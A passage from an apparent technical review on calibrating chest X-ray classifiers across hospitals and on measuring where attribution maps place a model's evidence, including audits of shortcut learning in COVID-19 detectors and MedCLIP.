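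Temperature scaling can't repair a prevalence shift by itself, because a logit of 0 stays at 0 whatever T is, and so no probability can cross 0.5. In the example with 10% prevalence, an output of 0.80 needs to become 0.31. Even with labels for every target film, the best T for the two-valued model would be exactly 1, because its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is 80%, which already matches its confidence. Yet its mean predicted probability is 36%, while only 10% of the films are positive.

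Platt scaling solves this by adding an intercept. In its usual form, it replaces each logit z with a + b × z and fits a and b to labelled data. A pure prevalence shift from 50% to 10% needs a = −2.2 and b = 1. The ranking still doesn't change if b is positive. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any non-decreasing curve from the old probabilities to the new ones, but it needs more data and can give the same prediction to films that had different scores.

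### From CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a T fitted at one hospital works at another. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on 191,027 frontal CheXpert films for ten passes through the data, and kept the version of each with the best mean AUROC on 202 validation films. They fitted a separate T for each network and finding on the same 202 films, then applied these values unchanged to the MIMIC-CXR test set.

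| Network and finding | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR | T | ECE on MIMIC-CXR, before and after scaling | Mean confidence on errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.022 / 0.028 | 0.833 / 0.864 |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.181 / 0.181 | 0.721 / 0.764 |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.049 / 0.046 | 0.791 / 0.819 |
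| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.100 / 0.105 | 0.702 / 0.741 |

AUROC fell by 7 to 13 points. For pneumothorax, the DenseNet did better on CheXpert and the ResNet did better on MIMIC-CXR. Zhang and colleagues conclude that results from the source hospital are an unreliable guide to choosing a network. The conclusion is sensible, but this reversal is weak evidence for it. At the reported prevalence of 3.5%, the CheXpert validation set contains about seven films with pneumothorax. The DenseNet's AUROC lead of 0.021 on that set would disappear if it ranked one of those seven below 29 more negative films. The networks' confidence intervals also overlap on MIMIC-CXR.

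Scaling hardly changed ECE in any of the four cases. The Brier score stayed the same or rose slightly; the largest increase was from 0.182 to 0.187, for the ResNet on effusion.

Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the mean confidence on errors, which rose in all four cases, and call this increase a safety risk. A doctor would indeed see wrong predictions reported with higher confidence. But any temperature T below 1 has this effect, so the main thing to explain is why the fitted T was below 1.

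The 202 validation films partly explain why calibration failed. A network version chosen for ranking those films well tends to look underconfident on them, which lowers T. The T values for pneumothorax also depend heavily on about seven positive films. And the source of the labels changed twice, from software in training to radiologists when fitting T, then back to software in MIMIC-CXR. These T values might have worked poorly even on new films from Stanford. Fitting T on several thousand other CheXpert films and checking it on a further set from Stanford would show whether the move to Boston caused the problem.

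The study reports neither the mean prediction nor the calibration intercept, so readers also cannot tell whether adjusting the intercept would have helped. The ResNet's ECE for pneumothorax was lower on MIMIC-CXR (0.022) than on CheXpert (0.080). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the rise in prevalence from 3.5% to 5.9%, but a 2.4-point rise is probably too small to explain a 5.8-point fall in ECE. The small size of the CheXpert set probably contributed, because ECE is biased upward in a sample of only 202 films.

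The same bias affects a comparison within MIMIC-CXR. The researchers compared 149 films that had none of the other 12 findings with 1,686 that had at least one, and ECE was mostly worse on the smaller group. They suggest that films with a single abnormality are less typical of CheXpert. But the smaller group would have a higher ECE by chance alone. It also has a higher rate of pneumothorax (20 of 147 usable films, or 14%). The reversal between the two networks did not appear in this group.

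To explain the reversal, Zhang and colleagues examined heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, an attribution method for convolutional networks. The heatmap centred on the upper right lung in 15 of the DenseNet's 18 confident and correct pneumothorax predictions, and in all eight of its confident false alarms. For its confident misses, the heatmaps highlighted the edges of the image. The ResNet, whose heatmaps were more spread out, made four confident false alarms. The researchers suggest that many Stanford cases occurred after a catheter was inserted on the right side, and that the DenseNet had learned to rely on that area.

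They describe this evidence as qualitative, and it is thin. If each of the 12 false alarms were equally likely to come from either network, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur about 39% of the time. They didn't run the simplest test of the explanation, which would be to count how often pneumothorax was on the right side in each dataset.

### Calibration under shift in eight tasks

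In a much larger 2025 calibration study, Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College trained 420 models on eight tasks, four with ordinary photographs and four with medical images. They compared five training methods and ten corrections applied after training, using the confidence version of ECE and the Brier score.

For single models, the most reliable approach was temperature scaling fitted on a mix of films and unrelated pictures of textures, such as fabric or bark. The researchers added about one picture for every ten films and labelled each picture as equally likely to belong to every class. Confident predictions on these pictures then incur a large loss, which favours a higher T and more cautious predictions. Across the eight tasks, corrections fitted with these pictures gave better calibration on shifted data than the same corrections fitted without them. More elaborate corrections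 fitted with the same pictures did no better than temperature scaling.

Two of the training methods also discourage extreme predictions. Label smoothing replaces the training labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values, here 0.975 and 0.025 for two-class tasks. Entropy regularisation penalises confident outputs. Models trained with both had the lowest uncorrected ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks. After a correction such as temperature scaling, however, no training method was consistently better than the standard one.

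Starting from a foundation model gave better calibration than training from random weights, both at the source and under shift. Averaging the predictions of three models (an ensemble) also improved calibration in both settings. For ensembles, calibrating each model before averaging worked better under shift than calibrating the average, and the texture pictures often made calibration worse.

The task was to separate chest X-rays labelled "No Finding" from those with disease. The models were trained on 129,732 CheXpert films, with 23,086 others used for validation and calibration, and tested on 25,000 films from MIMIC-CXR. The general results for texture pictures, foundation models and ensembles held here too, but often with a trade-off between the two datasets. For single models, corrections that improved calibration on MIMIC-CXR could make it worse on CheXpert. For ensembles, temperature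 scaling worked better before averaging on MIMIC-CXR and after averaging on CheXpert. Ensembles trained with label smoothing and entropy regularisation gave better uncorrected probabilities on MIMIC-CXR but had a worse ECE on CheXpert. Adjusting the temperature for each film according to how unusual it looked had little effect.

This is stronger evidence than four values of T fitted on 202 films, but it doesn't show what to do for pneumothorax or effusion, because predicting whether a film shows any disease is a different problem from giving a probability for one rare finding. The confidence version of ECE can also miss errors caused by prevalence. In the two-valued example, it would be 0 at 10% prevalence. Making predictions more cautious helps if the model is overconfident at the new hospital, but it can't lower an output of 0.80 to 0.31.

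### Where a source-fitted T did help

Temperature scaling did lower external ECE in a study of breast ultrasound. Wang (2026), in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, trained two networks to separate benign from malignant lesions on four public datasets and tested each dataset's models on the other three. The networks received either the whole image or a crop around the lesion. Wang fitted the temperature T only on validation images from the source dataset.

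| Network and input | External ECE before scaling | External ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, crop | 0.133 | 0.124 |
| Convolutional network, whole image | 0.161 | 0.146 |
| Vision transformer, crop | 0.187 | 0.156 |
| Vision transformer, whole image | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| Mean | 0.180 | 0.150 |

The mean log loss also fell, from 0.848 to 0.682. Wang fitted T only when the validation set had at least 40 images, including at least ten from each class, and limited it to between 0.5 and 5. Of the 240 external runs, 180 met these criteria, and the other 60 were included in the average without scaling. The average reduction in the scaled runs was therefore about 0.04, not 0.03.

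Scaling reduced the mean ECE on internal test images only slightly, from 0.187 to 0.183, partly because just 44 of the 80 internal runs qualified for scaling. Some internal test sets also had only about 50 images, so chance alone would keep their ECE high.

The ultrasound and X-ray results are consistent. A source-fitted T can correct only the overconfidence or underconfidence that appears in the source validation set. If a network is overconfident there and more so at the target, a T above 1 reduces the overconfidence at the target, but not enough. This probably explains the vision transformer's improvement. Zhang and colleagues got T values below 1, which made predictions more extreme on films where the networks were less accurate. Before applying a source-fitted T elsewhere, researchers should check whether it is above or below 1 and how many positive films it was fitted on.

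### Choosing a correction with the available labels

Without local labels, a hospital can't measure calibration, but it can compare its scanners, views and patients with those at the source. It can apply the prevalence correction if it knows its own prevalence and has good reason to think that little else differs. It can also try to estimate performance from the model's outputs. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tests several such methods on CheXpert, PadChest and the NIH images, with separate models for effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax.

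The simplest method uses the mean predicted probability as its estimate. If the flagged films have a mean probability of 0.8, it estimates that 80% of the flags are correct. This assumes that the model is calibrated, which is in doubt here. Average Threshold Confidence (ATC) instead chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source films above it equals the model's accuracy on those films. It then estimates target accuracy as the share of target films above the same threshold. Difference of Confidences (DoC) starts with the source accuracy and subtracts any fall in mean confidence between the source and target films.

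Flühmann and colleagues applied ATC and DoC separately to flagged and unflagged films, so that they could estimate all four kinds of outcome. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 films, and the method estimates that 60% of the flags and 95% of the negative results are correct. That gives 120 true positives and 40 missed cases, for an estimated sensitivity of 75%. The table gives the average error of each method's estimates on external data:

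| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities at face value | 0.124 | 0.103 | 0.476 | 0.079 |
| ATC | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.236 | 0.052 |
| ATC, flagged and unflagged films separately | 0.105 | 0.031 | 0.148 | 0.074 |
| DoC | 0.146 | 0.075 | 0.192 | 0.064 |
| DoC, flagged and unflagged films separately | 0.188 | 0.035 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

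The separate version of ATC did best overall, but its sensitivity estimates were off by more than 10 points on average, up from 4 points at the source. Its average error for AUROC was 0.074, close to the AUROC drops of about 0.08 that Zhang and colleagues found for three of their four pairs of network and finding. Estimates with that much error can't reliably detect a drop of this size, though they might detect a much larger one.

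Two simulations showed how the estimates fail. In one, the researchers added white bars to effusion films so that the bars usually indicated disease, then tested the model on films where the bars did so less and less often. The estimates fell with the model's performance, but by too little. In the other, they varied the prevalence of effusion from 5% to 95%, and every method gave poor estimates for some of the measures. The versions that treated flagged and unflagged films separately showed changes in sensitivity and specificity that had not happened. Ordinary temperature scaling did not consistently improve the face-value estimates. Flühmann and colleagues recommend using such estimates together with shift identification, although neither would detect annotation shift.

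Fitting T with a few local labels can help much more than reusing the T fitted at the source, at least in other areas of medicine. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tested blood-cell classifiers on images from a new scanner. The model was almost perfectly calibrated at the source, so the T fitted there was close to 1 and reduced target ECE only from 0.348 to 0.315. Fitting T with all the target labels reduced ECE to 0.070, and 32 labelled images were enough to come within 0.02 of that. *MedJev* (2026), which predicts outcomes such as death in hospital, reports that Platt scaling with 50 labelled cases cut ECE from 0.286 to about 0.03 without changing AUROC. With 200 cases, ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across its yes-or-no prediction tasks.

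Those numbers don't apply to rare findings on chest X-rays. Fifty randomly chosen films would include only one or two with a finding of 3% prevalence. Even if the slope is fixed at 1, the 95% interval for the intercept would then cover at least a fivefold error in the odds in either direction. Narrowing it to half a logit either way would take at least 530 films, about 16 of them positive. With few positives, fitting only the intercept is safer than fitting the slope as well, and isotonic regression is likely to fit noise. A hospital can get more positives by labelling extra films with high scores, but it must then weight the films to restore the usual mix, or the correction will be for the wrong prevalence.

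With several hundred positive films, a hospital can fit both the intercept and the slope, try a flexible curve, and check whether each scanner or view needs its own correction. It should split the films by patient and test the correction on patients whose films weren't used to fit it. A study that recalibrates should still report the frozen model's results, because only those come from an external test. If the model ranks films too poorly, the hospital needs to retrain it on local films or choose another model.

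## Measuring where the model's evidence lies in the image

Recalibration can correct a model's probabilities, but it doesn't change which parts of the image affect its output. To locate those parts, researchers compute an attribution map for each film and reduce it to a number they can compare between hospitals. Choices at both steps can change the result.

### How Grad-CAM builds a map

A convolutional network turns a film into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. In the DenseNet-121 from *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, a film of 320 by 320 pixels becomes 1,024 feature maps of 10 by 10 positions, so each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

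Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, proposed a way to combine the feature maps into one heatmap for a chosen finding. With z for the finding's logit, Aᵏ for feature map k and N for the number of positions, the steps are:

1. For each feature map, compute how fast z rises as the value at each position rises, and average over the positions: αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
2. Multiply each feature map by its weight αₖ and add the results.
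3. Replace negative values with zero, which gives L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge L to the size of the film.

Step 3 keeps only the positions that push the score up. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object and located the object less accurately. On a radiograph, the step also hides evidence against a finding, such as a sharp, clear angle at the base of the lung, which makes an effusion less likely.

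The maps are coarse because each value in the last layer covers a 32-pixel square, and the rim of air in a small pneumothorax can be narrower than that. A value can also depend on pixels well outside its square, so a highlight gives only a rough location.

### Why the map is no independent check on the score

Many convolutional networks, including the DenseNet-121, end by averaging each feature map over its positions. A linear layer then multiplies the averages by learned weights wₖ and adds a constant, the bias b:

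z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so we can add over the feature maps first. Let Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ be the weighted total at one position. Then z = b + (1/N) Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ, and therefore

Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ = N × (z − b)

M is the class activation map, which predates Grad-CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). They left out the bias and wrote the pooling as a sum, so the values in their map add up to the score itself.

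For these networks, the Grad-CAM map is M divided by N, with the negative values removed. This is because raising Aᵏ by one unit at any single position raises z by wₖ/N, so αₖ is wₖ/N. The saliency study confirmed this on eight NIH films, where the two calculations differed by less than 0.00002 on maps with values up to about 31.

Here is an example with only four positions, two in the lungs and two outside:

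| | Lung | Lung | Outside | Outside | Total | Logit if b = −1 | Share of Grad-CAM map in the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film A | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 1 | 8/9, or 89% |
| Film B | −1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2/9, or 22% |

Both films get a probability of 0.73, but the score doesn't show where the evidence lies, so a measure of location adds information. However, the attribution map uses the same features and weights as the score. If the network misclassifies a skin fold as the edge of a collapsed lung, the features that raise the logit also produce the highlight. A radiologist who sees a high probability beside a bright patch on the chest therefore doesn't have two independent pieces of evidence.

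The identity doesn't hold for the vision transformer that the saliency study also trained. This network divides the film into 400 patches and computes its score from a separate summary token, with no average pooling at the end. The researchers applied Grad-CAM to the patches in its last block, but the resulting map doesn't add up to the score.

### Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP

Integrated gradients differentiates the score with respect to the pixels themselves. It starts from a baseline image x′, moves in small steps to the real film x, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way:

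attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, proves that the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the baseline. This property is called completeness. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline. On a radiograph, this can hide evidence of a pneumothorax, because a pixel that is already black gets an attribution of zero even if the network relies on it, and the air in a pneumothorax is among the darkest parts of a film.

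LIME needs no gradients. It divides the film into patches of similar pixels, hides random sets of them, and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model to predict the output from the set of visible patches, and each patch's weight in the linear model is its attribution. The saliency study used 1,000 altered copies of each film and set the hidden patches to zero. Films altered this way look unlike anything in the training data, so part of the change in output may come from the blank areas themselves rather than from the loss of the image content they replaced.

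SHAP divides the difference between a film's score and an average score among the parts of the image. Each part's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. Calculating this exactly for thousands of pixels is infeasible, so the saliency study used an approximation similar to integrated gradients, with 50 random NIH films as baselines in place of the black image. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that with random baselines the attributions add up to the film's score minus the baselines' mean score. At another hospital, the attributions can therefore also reflect how that hospital's films differ from NIH films in contrast or framing.

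### From a map to a number

The simplest summary is containment, the share of the attribution that falls inside a chosen region. For a map L without negative values, a region R and the whole image Ω,

containment = Σ_{u∈R} L(u) / Σ_{u∈Ω} L(u)

Containment is also called the Anatomical Local Energy Ratio. A high-intensity version first discards the weaker values, so that low values spread across the image don't dilute a strong highlight. For example, the Lung Attention Ratio in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays* (2025) keeps only the top 20% of values. A report should specify whether "top 20%" means the strongest fifth of the pixels or the pixels above 80% of the maximum, because the second rule keeps far fewer pixels on a map with one sharp peak.

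Some studies measure the share of attribution that falls outside a region instead of inside it. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* measures the share outside the patient's body, which it takes to be the largest bright connected area on the film. The measure uses absolute values, so evidence against the finding counts as much as evidence for it. Removing the negative values from the same map could give a different share.

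Enrichment divides containment by the share of the image that the region covers:

enrichment = containment / (|R| / |Ω|)

Enrichment is 1 when attribution is spread evenly and 0 when all of it lies outside the region. Containment is undefined for a Grad-CAM map that is zero everywhere, which can happen when every position counts against the finding. The saliency study assigned such maps an enrichment of 1.

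The correction for area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. Suppose the lungs cover 30% of the average source image and 20% of the average target image:

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image covered by the lungs | 30% | 20% |
| Containment | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Enrichment | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Highest possible enrichment | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Attribution per pixel inside the lungs, relative to outside | 3.5 | 3.4 |

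Containment fell from 0.60 to 0.46, but the value expected from evenly spread attribution fell proportionally more, from 0.30 to 0.20. Enrichment, the ratio of the two, therefore rose from 2.0 to 2.3, so the drop in containment does not show that the model relies less on the lungs.

But the rise in enrichment doesn't prove that the model has become more focused on the lungs. Suppose the target films show the same chests with a wider margin, and the added margin gets as much attribution per pixel as the rest of the area outside the lungs. Containment would then fall to 0.47 and enrichment would rise to 2.3, very close to the values in the table, with no change in how the model uses the chest. If the added margin got no attribution, containment would stay at 0.60 and enrichment would rise to 3.0. The ratio in the last row is nearly constant because it compares the lungs with the area around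 them. Researchers should therefore publish containment and the region's share of the image alongside enrichment, so that readers can calculate the ratio.

### Comparing the map with a radiologist's marks

Containment and enrichment show whether the evidence lies in a plausible part of the body. To test whether it lies on the abnormality itself, researchers need a radiologist's box or outline around the finding.

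The pointing game counts a hit if the highest point of the map falls inside the radiologist's mark:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

A large marked region is easy to hit. If the box around an enlarged heart covers a fifth of the image, a random point would hit it 20% of the time, and a map that always peaked near the middle would do far better. A narrow rim of air is much harder to hit, especially with a map of 10 by 10 positions. Hit rates for different findings are therefore hard to compare without a reference. For part of the CheXpert data in the saliency study, separate radiologists provided a reference by each marking the single most representative point of a finding. Researchers can score these points the same way as the maps' peaks.

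Researchers measure overlap by keeping the part of the map above some cutoff, then dividing the area it shares with the radiologist's mark by the total area the two cover together. This ratio is called intersection over union. If the map's highlighted area has 400 pixels, the mark has 300 and they share 200, the ratio is 200/500, or 0.40.

Researchers have chosen different cutoffs. To draw boxes around objects in photographs, Zhou and colleagues kept values above 20% of the map's maximum, and Selvaraju and colleagues used 15%. The saliency study used Otsu's method, which finds the cutoff that best splits each map's values into a high and a low group. A box around an irregular abnormality also includes healthy tissue, so even a perfect map would have an overlap of less than 1 with the box. The CheXpert marks are outlines, while the NIH and VinDr-CXR marks are boxes, so part of any difference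 in overlap between CheXpert and the other two datasets comes from the type of mark.

Both measures need a real abnormality with a mark around it, so they can't be used on false alarms. Marks are also scarce, and in the saliency study 191 findings among the 21,834 NIH test films had them. Containment and enrichment need only a mask of the anatomy, so researchers can compute them for every flag, right or wrong.

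### Choosing the region

The region has to include the places where correct evidence can lie, and these differ between findings. In *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), maps for films that had each finding highlighted the heart for cardiomegaly, the edge of the lung for pneumothorax and, on lateral views, the angle at the base of the lung for effusion. A mask of the lungs alone leaves out most of the heart, so a model that recognised an enlarged heart from its outline could get a containment close to zero, while a model that wrongly used the lung tissue would score well.

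A different mix of findings can create a false difference in average containment between hospitals. Suppose that with a lung mask, average containment is 0.70 for pneumonia flags and 0.20 for cardiomegaly flags at both hospitals. If cardiomegaly makes up 10% of these flags at one hospital and 40% at the other, average containment is 0.65 at the first and 0.50 at the second.

The saliency study used a wider region for all findings. The researchers drew the tightest convex outline around the lungs and heart, then extended it downwards on both sides, because fluid and collapsed tissue often lie in the lowest corners of the chest cavity. They also expanded the outline by 2.5% of the image size in every direction. To check the final outline, they measured how much of the area marked by radiologists fell inside it. The average was 99.0% for CheXpert, 98.0% for VinDr-CXR and 96.3% for the NIH data,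 where some boxes extended over the chest wall.

A wide region is safer but makes the test weaker. If it covers half the image, enrichment can't exceed 2, and a pneumothorax model that responds to the heart still gets the full score. For a stricter test, researchers could choose a region for each finding before seeing any results, such as the heart for cardiomegaly and the lungs with a margin for pneumothorax.

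Checking whether attribution falls inside an anatomical region cannot rule out a shortcut inside the chest. For example, Zhang and colleagues suspected that their DenseNet relied on the upper right lung. Such a shortcut would produce attribution maps that fall almost entirely inside a lung mask.

### Checking the masks at the target hospital

The lung masks usually come from a segmentation network, which can also perform worse at a new hospital. Dense pneumonia can make part of a lung as white as the surrounding tissue, and the network may then leave that part out of the mask. The classifier's correct evidence in that part would count as outside the lungs, and containment would fall because the mask was wrong.

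For the NIH films, the saliency study used masks from CheXmask, a public collection that rates the quality of each mask by an estimated Dice coefficient. The Dice coefficient is twice the area where two masks overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. The researchers discarded masks with an estimate below 0.7, which left 21,564 of 21,834 films. They made masks for the other two datasets with HybridGNet, the network behind CheXmask. These masks had to include the heart and both lungs, and the lungs had to be side by side and cover between 10% and 70% of the image. All 720 CheXpert films passed, as did 2,999 of the 3,000 from VinDr-CXR.

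These tests catch only gross failures, since a mask that missed a third of one lung could easily pass. The study also reports a Dice coefficient of at least 0.995 between its lung masks and those in CheXmask. This suggests the software ran correctly, but the same network made both sets, so they could share the same mistakes. The radiologists' marks are better evidence because they were drawn without the network, but they cover only films with marked abnormalities. A team testing another hospital could outline the lungs and heart by hand on a few dozen films, including some with severe disease, and compare those outlines with the network's masks.

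### Randomising the weights

An attribution map should depend on what the model has learned. To test this, researchers replace some of the trained weights with random numbers, recompute the maps and compare them with the originals. If the maps barely change, they can't be evidence about the trained model. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) recounts earlier work of this kind, which found that a method called Guided Backpropagation acted largely as an edge detector, whatever the model's weights.

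The saliency study ran the test on 200 NIH films, first randomising the final layer and then the last block of the network as well. The table gives the mean rank correlation between the original and new Grad-CAM maps:

| Network | Final layer randomised | Final layer and last block randomised |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.030 | −0.006 |
| Vision transformer | −0.125 | 0.154 |

Both networks passed, since all four correlations are far below 1. The first column is a weak test for the DenseNet, because the DenseNet's map is a sum of feature maps weighted by the final layer, so random weights in that layer are almost bound to change it. A map that passes can also still point to the wrong place, even though it depends on the learned weights.

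### Comparing attribution methods

If two methods give similar results, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of one method. The saliency study computed enrichment with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP for the same flags and correlated the values. LIME and SHAP take much longer to compute, so the researchers used at most 500 films from each dataset. The rank correlations, as ranges over the three datasets, were:

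| Network | Methods compared | Correlation of enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.657 to 0.792 |
| DenseNet-121 | LIME and either of the others | 0.063 to 0.454 |
| Vision transformer | LIME and SHAP | 0.508 to 0.615 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM and either of the others | 0.079 to 0.222 |

LIME disagreed with the other two methods on the DenseNet, and Grad-CAM did on the transformer. The researchers therefore relied on LIME and SHAP for the transformer, although its Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation test. Methods can also agree on enrichment without agreeing on location, since one map could highlight the left lung and another the right with the same enrichment.

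In a position paper at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Elangovan and Ting argue that disagreement of this kind undermines many published claims about explanations. The paper concerns stability, meaning how similar a network's maps remain after further training. They trained three networks to classify chest X-rays as normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 or lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for the first ten passes through the data, and the whole network for the next ten. They compared maps from the 8th pass with maps from the 19th, using the 2,430 test films that all three networks had classified correctly both times.

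They made the maps with two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM++ uses higher-order derivatives to decide how much each position counts towards a feature map's weight. Stability is the overlap between the earlier and later maps, with a cutoff at 20% of the maximum:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
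| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 has the most stable maps with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable maps with Grad-CAM++. All three networks had an AUROC of at least 0.995 after the full training, so their AUROCs did not reveal the difference in stability. A developer could publish only the maps from the method that favours its product. A manufacturer could also change the method after a regulator had approved the device, and doctors would then see different maps even though the model had not changed.

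Only the top two networks changed places, and the ResNet came last with both methods, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the result when they call it a complete reversal. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is also not robust. The averages in the table give extra weight to rare classes, so tuberculosis, with 4% of the test films, accounts for over half of each average. In the paper's film-by-film comparison, the lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019. Within individual classes, the order of the two networks changes only for pneumonia. The Grad-CAM++ result is more robust, with DenseNet201 ahead by 0.127 in the film-by-film comparison.

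Elangovan and Ting accept the objection that the two methods measure different things, so their results need not agree. They say this is why anyone claiming stability must name the method, just as anyone claiming statistical significance must name the test. One clear example of disagreement is enough to support this point, and they provide one. Their advice to prefer networks such as DenseNet201, whose maps are similarly stable under both methods, has less support. They acknowledge that they measured consistency, not correctness, and a network can consistently highlight the wrong place.

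The experiment compared two stages of training rather than two hospitals, so it doesn't show how often the choice of method would change the result of an external test. But a single method can be misleading even when the model and the films are the same. Researchers comparing hospitals should fix the method, the layer and any cutoff in advance, then repeat the comparison with a second method that works differently, such as LIME if the first was Grad-CAM. If enrichment rises with one method and falls with the other, they can't conclude that the model's evidence has moved towards or away from the chest.

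## What attribution maps show at a new hospital

An auditor studies attribution maps from many films to find out what a classifier has learned to respond to, such as a marker in the corner of the image. A radiologist looks at the map for one film, hoping to tell whether the classifier was wrong to flag it. Maps have helped auditors find serious faults, but there is much less evidence that they help radiologists catch individual errors.

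### Auditing COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many research groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs almost perfectly. The groups often took positive films from one collection and negative films from another, so anything that distinguished the two collections also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such networks to find out what the networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

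They assembled two datasets. Dataset I combined 408 positive films from scientific publications and websites with the NIH films as negatives. Dataset II combined 1,596 positive films from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain with 96,270 negative PadChest films from a single hospital in the same region. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested each model on both.

The networks had AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new films from their own dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on films from the other dataset, losing roughly half of their advantage over chance. DeGrave and colleagues had expected Dataset II to cause fewer problems because its films came from one region, but networks trained on it also did much worse on outside data.

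Simpler networks showed the same drop. The drop also remained when the researchers counted a film in Dataset II as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They concluded that the networks had learned shortcuts, meaning features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease.

Attribution maps helped to identify the shortcuts. The researchers applied expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline films, to the disease classifiers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Zech and colleagues had also seen markers highlighted, but in a network trained to identify hospitals rather than disease.

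The researchers then edited films to check that the highlighted features really affected the output. The table gives their main examples, with the probabilities calculated from the reported logits:

| Edit | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a negative film's marker on a positive film | 10.00 | 4.37 | over 0.999 | 0.99 |
| Put a positive film's marker on a negative film | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |
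| Move the shoulders in a negative film to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.00001 | 0.008 |

The control was 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that no random edit lowered the positive film's logit by more than the marker did, and that for each of the other two edits, only four random edits raised the negative film's logit by more. These examples show that a marker can greatly change the output, but each row concerns a single film, so they don't show how often markers decided the result.

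DeGrave and colleagues also trained a generative network to redraw negative films as positive ones, and the reverse. The network changed the whiteness of the lungs, as real disease would, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers usually gave the redrawn films the opposite label, which confirms that the network changed features they used. However, this test can't separate the effects of the lungs and the markers, because both changed at once.

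An external test can't reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam as well at new hospitals as at the original one. If sicker patients are more likely to have AP (front-to-back) films at both hospitals, a classifier that relies on beam direction will do well on the external test too. They concluded from this that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts that work at both hospitals.

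According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the audit eventually covered hundreds of models, and changing the architecture mattered much less than changing the data. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative X-rays, and that developers audit a model before using it elsewhere.

### Chest drains and scanners in MedCLIP

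A shortcut can also lie inside the chest, where a map that highlights it looks reasonable. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. A network that recognises the tube will score well on treated patients, but the patients who most need to be flagged haven't been treated yet and so don't have the tube.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used probes instead of attribution maps to look for such shortcuts in MedCLIP, a vision-language model trained on chest X-rays. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal features at one depth, while the network stays fixed. The researchers attached 17 probes to MedCLIP's image network and trained them to detect pneumothorax on NIH films, and both pneumothorax and cardiomegaly on PadChest films. They tested the probes on other patients from the same dataset,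 so this audit was not an external test.

For pneumothorax on the NIH films, the final probe's AUROC was 0.840 with a drain and 0.812 without one. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier DenseNet-121 with a much larger gap, 0.940 with a drain and 0.770 without. MedCLIP may rely less on drains, but the drain labels are too poor to be sure. People labelled the drains on positive films, but another network labelled those on negative films and marked 46% of the negative test films as having a drain, which seems far too many. The researchers also checked five films by eye and found drains in three that were labelled as having none.

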